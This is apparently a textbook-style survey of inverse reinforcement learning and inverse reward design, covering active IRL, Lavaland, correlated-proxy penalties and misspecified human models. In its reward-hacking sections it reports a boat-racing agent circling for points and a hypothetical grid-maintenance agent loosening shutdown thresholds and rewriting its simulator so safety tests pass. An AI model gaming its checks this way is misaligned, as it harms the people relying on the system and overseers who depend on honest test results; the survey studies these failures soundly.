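Giving varied demonstrations takes time, and an agent can save the demonstrator some of that time by asking for the demonstrations it would learn most from. In active IRL, the agent picks a starting state and the person shows what she would do from there. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that earlier rules for picking the state can waste every request.

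A natural rule is to ask wherever the agent is least sure what the person will do. Suppose the agent has narrowed the garden's owner down to the two candidates on the ridge, considers them equally likely, and can watch her set out from one of three gates. The table gives uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

| Starting gate | Chance of the first route if she dislikes walking | Chance if she likes walking | Uncertainty about her choice | Expected information about her reward |
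|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original one (long or short route) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.72 bits | 0 |
| Two grass-free paths, of 2 and 4 steps | 0.88 | 0.2 | 0.995 bits | 0.37 bits |
| Two identical paths | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 |

The rule selects the third gate, where she chooses at random, so her choice reveals nothing about her. The agent's beliefs therefore don't change, and the rule selects the third gate again. Bajgar and colleagues show this happening in a small grid world with a "jail", a state that nobody can leave. No action there is better than any other, so the demonstrator's behaviour stays as unpredictable as possible, and the only earlier method designed to request whole trajectories can keep requesting demonstrations from the jail forever.

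One of the two replacements, Reward-EIG, uses the expected information gain about the reward, shown in the last column of the table, and would choose the second gate. The other, PAC-EIG, is for an agent that only needs to act well. For each state and action, the agent's current plan may be correct, nearly correct or wrong compared with that action, and PAC-EIG requests the demonstration expected to reveal the most about which of these is true. Once the agent knows that one action is better than another, PAC-EIG does not request demonstrations to learn how much better it is, while Reward-EIG may.

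Bajgar and colleagues prove a bound on the expected number of demonstrations PAC-EIG needs before the agent's plan is, with high probability, within a chosen distance of the best one. They describe it as the first such guarantee for active IRL with a demonstrator who makes mistakes. The guarantee requires that the agent know β in advance and that the demonstrator's mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula. The agent chooses only where the demonstrator starts, not the environment.

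## Inferring what a designer meant from the reward she wrote: the Lavaland experiment

A demonstrator can give more evidence by starting from another gate, but a designer typically provides just one reward function and the environment she had in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked how much an agent can learn from those. In their running example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to drive to a target across lawns and dirt paths. She writes a reward that favours short trips and penalises grass, but the deployed robot encounters lava, which she never thought about.

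### Reward design and its inverse

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from the reward design problem, which Satinder Singh and colleagues formulated in 2010. It consists of the true reward, an environment, the set of proxy rewards the designer can choose from, and an agent model, which gives the probability of each trajectory for an agent with a given proxy. The designer must choose the proxy that leads the agent to the behaviour she values most. Singh and colleagues studied agents with limited abilities, which sometimes do better with a reward that differs from the true one. In IRD, the designer's abilities are limited instead, so she knows what she wants but can misjudge which proxy will produce it.

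In the inverse problem, the agent knows the environment, the agent model, the set of possible proxy rewards and the one the designer chose, and must infer the true reward. Mindermann and colleagues point out that the set of possible true rewards can differ from the set of possible proxies, so the model allows for a designer who wants something she cannot express as a proxy.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this inference to the way people interpret speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that the rest are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. The conclusion depends on what else the speaker could have said, just as the meaning of the garden owner's proxy depended on her menu.

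To turn this into a formula, let *w* be the weights of a candidate true reward and *w̃* the weights of the proxy. Let *f*(*w̃*) be the average feature counts of a robot that optimises the proxy in the training environment. Then *w*·*f*(*w̃*) is how well that robot does, on average, if the candidate is the true reward. The designer chooses among proxies by the Boltzmann formula:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) = \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot f(\tilde w)}}{\tilde Z(w)}, \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int e^{\beta\, w \cdot f(v)}\, dv$$

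The integral runs over every proxy *v* she could have written. Multiplying by the prior gives the posterior:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \;\propto\; \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot f(\tilde w)}}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

The denominator *Z̃*(*w*) has to stay in the formula because it differs from one candidate to the next, so the final rescaling in Bayes' rule doesn't make up for dropping it. In the garden, the owner's proxy sent the robot the long way, which is worth −5 whether the grass penalty is 0 or 2, so the numerator is the same for both candidates. The candidates differ only in the value of the route she passed up, which is −3 for an owner who doesn't mind grass and −7 for one who does. That route enters the formula only through the denominator, so the denominator is all that distinguishes the two candidates.

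### Two ways around the integral

Computing *Z̃*(*w*) is hard because the integral covers infinitely many proxies, or at least a great many, and evaluating the integrand at any one of them requires solving a planning problem to find out what the robot would do with that proxy. Statisticians call a posterior with such a term doubly intractable. The usual sampling methods for Bayesian inference avoid computing a posterior's overall scaling constant, but they still have to compute *Z̃*(*w*) because it differs for each candidate *w*.

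One approximation, Sample-Z, replaces the integral with a sum over a random sample of proxies. The agent solves the planning problem for each sampled proxy and can then use the resulting feature counts for every candidate true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it helped to add the candidate itself to the sum, as if it were one more proxy. (They print this extra term without its exponential, apparently by mistake.)

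The garden example suggests why it helps. Suppose the owner can write a grass penalty of 0, 2 or 3, but the sample contains only 2 and 3. Both send the robot the long way, so she appears to have had no other route to choose, and the posterior for *g* = 2 stays at 0.5. Adding each candidate to its own sum restores the short route for an owner who doesn't mind grass, and the posterior rises to 0.758. Using all three penalties gives 0.815.

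The other approximation, MaxEnt-Z, integrates over trajectories instead of proxies:

$$\tilde Z(w) \;\approx\; \left(\int e^{\,w \cdot f_\zeta}\, d\zeta\right)^{\beta}$$

The expression in brackets is the normalising constant of maximum entropy IRL, in which a demonstrated route ζ has probability exp(*w*·*f*) divided by that constant. The probabilities of independent demonstrations multiply, so the probability of *n* of them is the exponential of *n* times *w*·(their average feature counts), divided by the constant to the power *n*. Replacing *n* with β and the average with *f*(*w̃*) gives the approximate IRD likelihood. The agent therefore works out what the robot would do with the proxy in training, treats that behaviour as β expert demonstrations, and runs ordinary IRL. The more competent it believes the designer to be, the more demonstrations it counts the behaviour as. In the garden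 with β at 2, it counts the behaviour as two long walks and arrives at 0.982, the same result as after two real ones.

The same algorithm can process a demonstration and a proxy reward function, even though they look very different, once the agent has translated the proxy into behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't find this surprising, because they assume that a proxy is only a statement about which behaviour is good in the training environment.

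The shortcut, MaxEnt-Z, also replaces the designer's menu of penalties with the list of possible trajectories. In the garden it therefore gives 0.881 for every menu, including the one with ten extra values, for which the full model gave 0.632. This could be called an improvement, since nobody knows what was on the menu, but the list can include trajectories that were never available to the designer. Suppose the garden has a third route, with four steps and two grass cells. No grass penalty would send the robot that way, because the short route crosses the same amount of grass in fewer steps. MaxEnt-Z still counts this route as one the owner rejected when she set the penalty, and its posterior rises from 0.881 to 0.904.

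### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method in Lavaland, a simulated grid with dirt, grass, lava and a target. The true reward favoured reaching the target quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. One robot optimised the proxy literally. The others ran IRD with one of the two approximations and then planned for the worst case. The researchers measured the share of test runs in which the robot entered lava.

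The experiment has four versions of the problem. In the side-effects version, the robot has a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava. The proxy reward therefore includes a weight for lava but, as in the garden, training without lava gives no evidence about what that weight should be.

The second condition is about reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high proxy reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score points by hitting targets along the route and earn nothing directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well an agent raced. Their agent found a lagoon where it turned in circles and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into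 other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

Lavaland reproduces the problem with two terrain sensors, each with its own indicators for grass, dirt and target. In training the sensors always give matching readings, so Alice gets the same behaviour whichever one her reward relies on. On the test map, the first sensor registers lava as a target and the second registers it as grass. If Alice's proxy reward relies on the first sensor, a robot that follows it literally may head for the lava when it is closer than the real target. An IRD robot treats a reward based on the second sensor as just as likely, and with worst-case planning it goes to a target that both sensors register as one.

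The boat race is only partly comparable, because IRD assumes that the proxy leads to good behaviour in the training environment. OpenAI's agent trained in the same game it exploited, where circling the lagoon scores more than finishing the race normally can. An IRD agent that took this game as its training environment would conclude that the designers probably wanted the circling. To infer that they wanted a race, it would need to know that they had pictured a course on which a boat earns more points as it progresses.

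In the other two conditions, the robot receives 50 numbers for each cell instead of ready-made terrain indicators. The numbers are drawn at random from a distribution that depends on the terrain. The intended proxy assigns +1 to the target, +0.1 to dirt and −0.2 to grass, and omits lava because the designer forgot it might exist. In the raw-observations condition, the proxy is a linear regression that predicts these values from the 50 numbers, fitted to 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. In the classifier condition, a classifier first labels each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy gives the cell the value for that label. Both proxies therefore assign values to lava cells, although the designer never chose a value for lava.

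With ready-made indicators, the IRD robots reliably avoided both the side effect and the reward hacking. They did about as well with raw observations, which is more impressive because they had no indicator for lava. The classifier condition was much harder for every method.

The literal robot did worse there because a classifier can only output dirt, grass or target, and one lava cell mislabelled as a target can be enough to draw the robot to it. If the classifier made that mistake on one lava cell in ten, a map with 20 lava cells would contain at least one false target 88 per cent of the time. IRD had a different difficulty, because it looks for rewards that are linear in the 50 raw numbers, but the training behaviour it has to explain comes from a robot that planned on the labels, which are not a linear function of those numbers. The inference must find a linear reward that reproduces the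 behaviour and also estimate how uncertain that reward is. Finding the reward is considerably easier with raw observations, since the proxy itself is linear in those numbers.

Instead of having people write the proxies, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew them at random in the conditions with indicators and used a fixed recipe in the others, so the experiment tests the inference and the planner but not the assumption about how designers behave. The experiment also measures only visits to lava, not whether the robot reached its target, so a robot that never left its starting cell would have had a perfect score. The only unfamiliar terrain on the test maps was harmful, which is the best possible case for a cautious robot.

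### Planning for the worst case

The IRD robots owed their caution to the planner. It applies the worst-case rule from the garden to a set of weights sampled from the posterior:

$$\zeta^* = \arg\max_{\zeta}\; \min_{w \in \{w_i\}}\; w \cdot f_\zeta$$

Here the same *w* must be used for the whole trajectory. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried taking the minimum separately at each step. This is more pessimistic, because the worst values for different cells can come from different sampled rewards. In a preliminary comparison it was substantially more robust, which they attributed to the limited number of samples. If there are two dangerous terrains, a planner that takes one minimum per trajectory needs a sampled reward that penalises both, while a planner that takes one per step needs only two rewards that each penalise one of them.

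Both planners need a reference point, an outcome that counts as zero reward. The choice of outcome doesn't affect which plan a robot picks if it maximises expected reward, because moving the zero changes every plan's average by the same amount. But it can greatly affect which plan a worst-case planner chooses, because the shift may be different under each candidate reward.

The garden example shows how. With standing still as the baseline, the lava route (3 steps and a lava penalty of 0 or 6) had a worst score of −9 and the dry route (7 steps) scored −7, so the robot took the dry route. If the lava route is the baseline instead, it scores 0 under either candidate reward. The dry route scores −4 if lava is harmless and +2 if it is harmful, so its worst score is −4 and the robot crosses the lava, although its beliefs have not changed. When there are only two plans, the robot chooses the baseline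 plan unless the other is better under every reward in the set.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered three less arbitrary reference points. The first is the starting state, which makes the robot tend to stay where it is when it is very unsure. The second is the behaviour that the proxy produced in training, which makes the robot favour what it would have done there. The third is the logarithm of the maximum entropy normalising constant, computed separately for each candidate reward. It measures how good the available trajectories are under that candidate, so the robot judges a plan against its alternatives. The three reference points give the two routes the following scores, with the long garden route as the training behaviour.

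| Reference point | Worst score of the lava route | Worst score of the dry route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | −9 | −7 | Dry |
| Behaviour in training | −4 | −2 | Dry |
| Log of the normalising constant | −2.1 | −4.0 | Lava |

The last row differs because a needless detour falls 4 short of the best available route, whereas crossing harmful lava falls only 2 short.

The training behaviour worked best in Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, which meant that a robot could usually find a trajectory like the ones it knew. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. They made this comparison on the side-effects and reward-hacking versions of Lavaland before running the main experiment there, so the results show what IRD can do with a planner already suited to that world.

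Worst-case planning can also make the robot avoid unfamiliar things that might be good. Suppose a new kind of cell is worth either −6 or +20, with equal chances. Crossing it is worth +7 on average, but the worst-case robot will walk five extra steps to avoid it every time, so it will never find out what the cell was worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that using the posterior to decide what to ask the designer would solve this, and Mindermann and colleagues later used it that way. More proxies can also narrow the uncertainty. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) adapts the IRD observation model to a designer who writes a separate proxy for each training environment.

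### Restraining the agent without modelling the designer

An agent can also be cautious without any theory of how the designer chose her proxy. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving such as typical human driving. They require a proxy to correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, average speed correlates with short commutes under typical human driving, but the correlation breaks when automated cars block the on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do.

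Their remedy is to penalise the agent for departing from the base policy. It chooses the policy π that maximises

$$J(\pi, \tilde R) \;-\; \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2\!\left(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}}\right)}$$

*J* is the average proxy reward, and μ is how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. The χ² term measures how far those frequencies are from the base policy's. The correlation is *r*, and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. The penalty is zero if the correlation is perfect and infinite if the agent does something the base policy never does. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this objective, suitably rescaled, gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward over the base policy.

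In the traffic simulation, the base policy had a true reward of −2.28 (in thousands), and optimising the proxy without the penalty lowered it to −57.38. With the penalty it was −1.15, close to the −0.93 of an agent trained on the true reward. In a simulated pandemic, the penalty also prevented reward hacking but achieved much less of the possible improvement. The best variant reached −10.24, compared with −12.26 for the base policy and −2.65 for training on the true reward. These figures are for the best penalty strength in each case, and finding that strength requires measuring the true reward.

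Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) raise that objection in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, and their method is closer to the planner in IRD. Their agent looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable of all rewards that have a given correlation, *r*, with the proxy. These rewards all have the same average under the base policy, so the base policy serves as the reference point, much as the training behaviour did in Lavaland. Where the base policy never goes, the least favourable reward can be arbitrarily bad. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the agent too cautious, and they offer a version that considers only rewards linear in known features. It had the best worst-case results when the true reward used those features, but did less well when the true reward used others. The agent still needs a value for *r*, which plays the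 role that β and the menu play in IRD. They searched for the value with the best worst-case return and found 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for a simulation of insulin dosing.

These agents and an IRD robot would respond to lava in the same way, since neither Alice's tests nor an ordinary base policy includes it. They differ over unfamiliar places made of familiar materials. An IRD robot that has learned the weight on dirt can apply it to a dirt path it has never seen. An agent that relies on correlation, without the restriction to known features, has no information about that path, but it also doesn't need information about what the designer was thinking.

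Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses disagreement as the warning sign. The agent keeps several estimates of each action's value and several annotators' ratings of its reward, and it divides the average estimate by a number that grows as the estimates or the ratings diverge. On a 10 × 10 grid with three traps that give a deceptive reward, this cut visits to the traps by 93.6 per cent, from about 4,290 to 274 over the last 100 episodes. The average reward fell from 166 to 1.2. Singha describes the low reward as intentional, because the high one had come from the traps. But the real goal gives a reward of 10, so the agent probably failed to reach it much of the time. As in Lavaland, an agent that did nothing would look successful if only accidents were counted. The annotators were simulated, and the method depends on their ratings or the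 value estimates diverging wherever the reward is wrong. If every annotator has forgotten about lava, their ratings will not diverge.

### How much information a fixed proxy would need

In Lavaland, a robot that takes its reward literally harms only itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider what happens when a very capable agent takes a fixed proxy literally in a complicated world. They compare the outcome with two baselines. One is a policy chosen in complete ignorance, such as a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network, which falls over and stays on the ground. The other is a superintelligent agent that rearranges the world to maximise an arbitrary reward. In the situations they consider, the first outcome is much better than the second, and they call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the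 two.

Their main theorem gives a lower bound on how much information about the true reward *r*\* the proxy *r̂* must contain to keep the agent above that threshold:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{D}{p}$$

*D* grows with the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome. For each outcome, consider the probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might be in; *p* is the highest of these averages. When *p* is small, any one safe outcome will probably be unattainable, so the proxy has to cover roughly 1/*p* alternatives. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for an agent that maintains a company's software, specifying one outcome might take terabytes and the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of them.

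They also describe an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for avoiding outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, and it rewrites the simulator so the tests still pass. A designer could forbid both tricks once she had seen them, but there are too many others for her to list in advance.

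The theorem assumes that knowing the true reward of one outcome doesn't help predict the reward of any other. Lavaland is at the opposite extreme, since a single weight applies to every lava cell on every map. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes fall into groups that share a reward. They argue that this grouping hardly helps if the outcomes within each group are either all attainable or all unattainable. Real tasks presumably lie between the two extremes, and how much information a safe proxy needs depends heavily on where they lie.

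An agent that relies on inference alone is still subject to this argument. A robot that takes the worst case at each step is still maximising one fixed reward function, the lowest value that any sampled reward gives to each cell, and everything it has learned about the designer's wishes came from her proxy. However, Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, even a proxy with very little information can produce better results than no information, provided the agent stays close enough to the uninformed policies. The proof shows that a suitable degree of restraint exists but gives no way to find it without knowing the true reward. They also propose letting the agent revise the proxy as it watches the designer's reactions and asks her about outcomes it is unsure of.

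## When the demonstrator does not behave as the method assumes

An agent that watches its designer's reactions is again inferring wishes from behaviour, so it needs a good model of how people act. Most IRL methods assume that people choose perfectly or make the random mistakes of Boltzmann choice, but many human errors are systematic. Suppose the garden's owner doesn't mind grass but takes the long route every day out of habit. Under the Boltzmann formula, each walk multiplies the odds that she minds grass by e². After ten walks, the agent considers it about 485 million times as likely that she minds grass as that she doesn't, and further walks make it more certain.

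### What a robust model tolerates

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out which errors of this kind the standard models can tolerate. It considers an algorithm that assumes one rule for how rewards lead to behaviour, while the person follows another. The algorithm has enough data to determine her policy exactly, and it returns a reward that would produce that policy under the assumed rule. The assumed rule is robust to the real one if the returned reward is equivalent to the true reward, whatever the true reward is.

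Two rewards can be called equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. The stricter standard matters when an agent cannot find the best policy and has to choose among worse ones.

The optimality model, in which the demonstrator never errs, is not robust to any error even by the looser standard. Under this model, her behaviour shows only which actions are best in each state. If she shows a different set of actions, the algorithm treats those as the best and returns a reward with different optimal policies.

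Boltzmann choice tolerates more mistakes because it allows for some bad actions, and the algorithm treats the most frequent actions as best. By the looser standard, it works for any demonstrator who takes every action occasionally and the best actions most often. Suppose an owner with a step penalty of 1 and a grass penalty of 2 takes the long route only 60 per cent of the time, not the 88 per cent the formula predicts. If the algorithm knows the step penalty, it infers a grass penalty of 1.2, which still makes the long route best.

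However, this guarantee covers only the environment in which the algorithm observed her. If the dry route in another garden takes 6 steps and the short one still has 3 steps and 2 grass cells, the owner would prefer the dry route (−6) to the short one (−7). With a grass penalty of 1.2, the robot scores the short route at −5.4, so it crosses the grass.

By the stricter standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong β, and the maximum causal entropy model tolerates only a wrong weight on entropy. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), Skalse and Abate place the overall robustness of the maximum causal entropy model between that of the other two models.

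### A wrong discount factor

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor, even by the looser standard. Suppose the owner can borrow 100 today and repay 108 next year, and each unit of money is worth one unit of reward. Her yearly discount factor is 0.90, so the loan is worth 100 − 0.90 × 108 = 2.8 to her. If β is 1, she accepts such loans 94 per cent of the time.

An algorithm that assumes a discount factor of 0.95 values the loan at 100 − 0.95 × 108 = −2.6 and predicts that she will refuse it. It has to add 5.4 to the reward for borrowing to explain why she accepts, as if she valued borrowing itself. A robot that combined this reward with her real discount factor would accept a loan that required her to repay 115, which would leave her 3.5 worse off.

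The cause is potential shaping, which leaves behaviour unchanged only if the discount factor is right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, illustrate this with three states, where a traveller can go straight to her destination or stop on the way. Add γ*x* to the reward for reaching the stop and subtract *x* from the reward for the next move. For a traveller with discount factor γ, the two changes cancel. For one with discount factor γ′, stopping gains

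$$(\gamma - \gamma')\,x$$

With discount factors of 0.95 and 0.90, the gain is 5 if *x* is 100 and 500 if *x* is 10,000. An algorithm that assumes 0.95 cannot learn *x* from behaviour, because it predicts the same choices for every value of *x*. If nothing else limits *x*, even a tiny error in the discount factor can therefore do a lot of damage.

A wrong transition function causes a similar problem. The owner preferred the stepping stones to the bridge because she fell in on only one crossing in ten. Her reward was −10 for a wet crossing and 0 for a dry one, so the stones averaged −1, against −2 for the bridge. An algorithm that knows her rewards for the bridge and for a dry crossing, but thinks she falls in half the time, could explain her preference by giving a wet crossing a reward of −2. It would then send her across stones where she falls in three times in ten, for an average reward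 of −3, when the bridge would give her −2.

### Small errors with large effects

The 2023 analysis only determines whether two rewards are equivalent, so it does not show whether a slightly wrong discount factor does much harm. In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate used a measure of distance between rewards that is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart.

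They prove that in any environment where actions make a difference, none of the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5 if the discount factor or the transition function is wrong by any amount.

Another theorem covers small errors of any kind in the predicted behaviour. If behaviour changes continuously with the reward, as it does under Boltzmann choice, an arbitrarily small error can lead the algorithm to a reward with almost the opposite ranking. For example, with a step penalty of 1, an owner whose grass penalty is 1.01 takes the long route 50.5 per cent of the time, and one whose penalty is 0.99 takes it 49.5 per cent of the time, even though their preferences are opposite.

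Skalse and Abate show that ruling out very small rewards doesn't avoid this as long as every reward of some fixed size remains possible, because a reward can consist of large amounts that cancel out and a tiny amount that decides the ranking.

These are worst-case results, in which a single pair of rewards is enough to break a guarantee, and they don't show how often such pairs arise in practice. Restricting the possible rewards can rule out some of these pairs, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward. If the algorithm had been unable to assign reward to signing contracts, it could not have explained the owner's borrowing that way, and the poor fit might have alerted someone to the wrong discount factor.

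### Demonstrators with known biases

The experiments in *Human irrationality* (2021) test how much a wrong model of the demonstrator matters for particular biases. The demonstrators are simulated, so their true rewards and biases are known. They act in randomly generated environments and in a driving task. An algorithm infers each demonstrator's reward twice, once with the correct model of her bias and once assuming she follows the Boltzmann formula with β at 10. Using the wrong model reduced accuracy far more than the differences between the biases did.

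One demonstrator is myopic and looks at most four steps ahead. Her grid has one reward at the bottom and another at the top, but she can only see the bottom one from where she starts, so she goes there. A Boltzmann demonstrator would do that only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one. Because the algorithm assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator, it infers this about the rewards, although she never compared them.

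Some biases made the reward easier to infer when the method used the correct model of the demonstrator. Under the Boltzmann formula, for instance, the method can infer how strongly the garden's owner prefers the long route from how often she takes it. If she never erred, she would always take it, and the method could infer only that she prefers it. But this advantage depends on knowing how the demonstrator errs, which is much harder with real people than with simulated ones.

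### What she wants and how she plans

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot reveal both a person's reward and her biases, however much of it is observed. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is whatever process turns her reward into behaviour, including all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, and many pairs of planner and reward produce the same one. The table lists five explanations for an owner who takes the long route.

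| How she plans | What she wants | Why she takes the long route |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly sensibly | Few steps and no grass | It is the better route |
| She does the same thing whatever she wants | Nothing | She would take it under any reward |
| She takes the largest immediate reward | One point for each move she in fact makes | Every move on it earns a point |
| She takes the smallest immediate reward | To lose no points, though each move she in fact makes costs one | Every move on it loses a point |
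| She does what a sensible person with the opposite reward would do | Many steps and plenty of grass | It is the worse route by her own standards |

For any reward, one can construct a planner that turns it into the demonstrator's actual policy. Observing her in more environments doesn't help, because all five explanations can match her behaviour everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann make this point by assuming the agent already knows her complete policy. Everitt and colleagues had proved a related result about agents that observe a corrupted reward. Applied here, it means that whatever the agent does, under some possible reward it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose.

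When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair. Running the planner on the reward in any correct pair produces the owner's policy, so the pair's program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The second, third and fourth explanations add only a few lines to the policy's program, so they are about as short as any explanation can be. The fifth reverses the signs in the first, which takes very little extra code.

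The sensible explanation is probably longer than the three degenerate ones, because it has to specify all her biases and how strong they are. Armstrong and Mindermann mention anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, and ask why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that people from different cultures, and even the same person on different occasions, disagree about what is rational, so her policy does not settle which sensible explanation is right. They offer this part of the argument as a conjecture. Even if it is wrong, choosing the simplest explanation still does not distinguish what she wants from its exact opposite.

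The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol. The conclusion also does not rule out IRL that makes normative assumptions, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's term for assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that observation alone cannot supply. Boltzmann choice is one such assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, since people often agree about when somebody is acting against her own interests.

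### The same problem with a proxy

A designer's choice of proxy raises the same problem. Her way of turning what she wants into a reward function takes the place of the planner, and the agent sees only the resulting proxy. That proxy is consistent with a designer who writes exactly what she wants, one who would write the same proxy whatever she wanted, and one who writes the opposite of what she wants. The result by Everitt and colleagues applies quite directly, since a flawed proxy is a corrupted version of the true reward.

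Preferring simple explanations has a different effect in IRD, where one of the shortest explanations is that the designer wrote exactly what she wants. This is much more sensible than explaining a person's behavior by a reward for every move she happens to make, and it is often roughly right in the training environment. But taking the written reward literally also sent the robot into the lava, so IRD must separately assume that the designer was thinking only about the training environment.

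One advantage of IRD is that engineers can inspect or simulate the software that turns a proxy into robot behaviour, but not the planning in a demonstrator's head. Engineers still have to make assumptions about how the designer translated her wishes into the proxy.

### Learning the planner

An agent can learn how a person plans if it gets some information about her reward from elsewhere. Suppose the owner tells the algorithm that she gets nothing out of signing contracts. If β is known to be 1, her 94 per cent acceptance rate for loans implies a discount factor of 0.90, which the algorithm can use to interpret her other choices.

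Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, explore whether an algorithm can learn such biases from data. Armstrong and Mindermann describe one promising approach, in which a flexible model of the planner starts as noisily rational and adapts to the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. Starting from noisy rationality is a normative assumption, because it favours explanations in which the person is fairly sensible over those in which she wants the opposite of what she does.

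Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman specified particular biases in advance, such as planning only a few steps ahead, and inferred a person's bias and preferences together. This can work well if the person's real bias is among those specified.

### Reading a teacher

People may also behave differently because they know a robot is learning from them. In an example from *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019), pavement is known to be allowed, and a robot has to learn whether it may walk on grass too. If grass is allowed, a person who is just going somewhere uses grass and pavement equally often, while a person teaching the robot always uses the grass to show that it is allowed.

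Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed, then sees a person take the pavement. If it assumes she is just going somewhere, the probability that grass is allowed falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If it assumes she is teaching, the probability falls to zero. A robot that mistakes an ordinary pedestrian for a teacher therefore rules out grass on very weak evidence.

Milli and Dragan prove that a robot that mistakes a teacher for an ordinary actor does at least as well as one that mistakes an ordinary actor for a teacher. A robot that expects ordinary behaviour does at least as well with a teacher as with an ordinary actor, because by assumption a teacher adapts her behaviour to help that robot learn. With an ordinary actor, that robot does at least as well as one that expects teaching, because its model of the actor is correct.

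They tested this on demonstrations Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people recruited online. The participants moved through grids with a goal worth 10 points and tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible reward functions. Participants earned two cents per point. Some earned points only for their own moves. The others knew that another person would learn from their demonstration and that they would also earn the points that person scored. These teachers were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles.

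Milli and Dragan then had two simulated robots guess which of the eight rewards each participant had. One robot assumed that participants were teaching, and the other assumed that they were behaving ordinarily. As the theory predicts, the first robot did significantly worse with ordinary participants than the second did with teachers. More surprisingly, the first also did slightly worse than the second with teachers, though that difference was not significant.

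Part of the reason may be that people told to teach don't always do so. The teaching model fitted better than the ordinary model for only 70 per cent of the teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the teaching model only 70 per cent of the time, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90 per cent, while the other robot was hardly affected. The robot that expected teaching was still the more accurate of the two in that simulation, so the real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways as well.

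A model that mixed teaching and ordinary behaviour predicted the teachers' moves much better, but giving it to the robot did not improve the robot's guesses. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that a model can get better at predicting behaviour and worse at inferring its cause. Suppose only people who want *B* ever take a certain route. Seeing someone take it identifies what she wants, however common the model thinks the route is among such people. Getting its frequency right improves the predictions but not the inference, which depends on how well the model handles routes that several kinds of people take. In their example, the model that gives the observed behaviour four times the probability gives the true wants a joint probability of only 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the other model. (The paper prints the last figure with an exponent one too high.)

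### When the error stays bounded

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) find, like Skalse and Abate, that small, adversarially chosen biases can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they also identify assumptions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. A better model is more clearly useful when those assumptions hold. They report that experiments on control tasks, with simulated and human data, support the theory.

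Many of their results assume strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that the log-likelihood curves downwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction as the reward weights change, so a small change in the data cannot move its peak far. The garden example satisfies this if the step penalty is fixed at 1 and the grass penalty stays within limits. If the owner takes the long route 82 per cent of the time instead of 80, the estimated grass penalty only rises from 1.69 to 1.76. If the step penalty can vary too, the condition fails, because a line of combinations of the two penalties fits her walks equally well.

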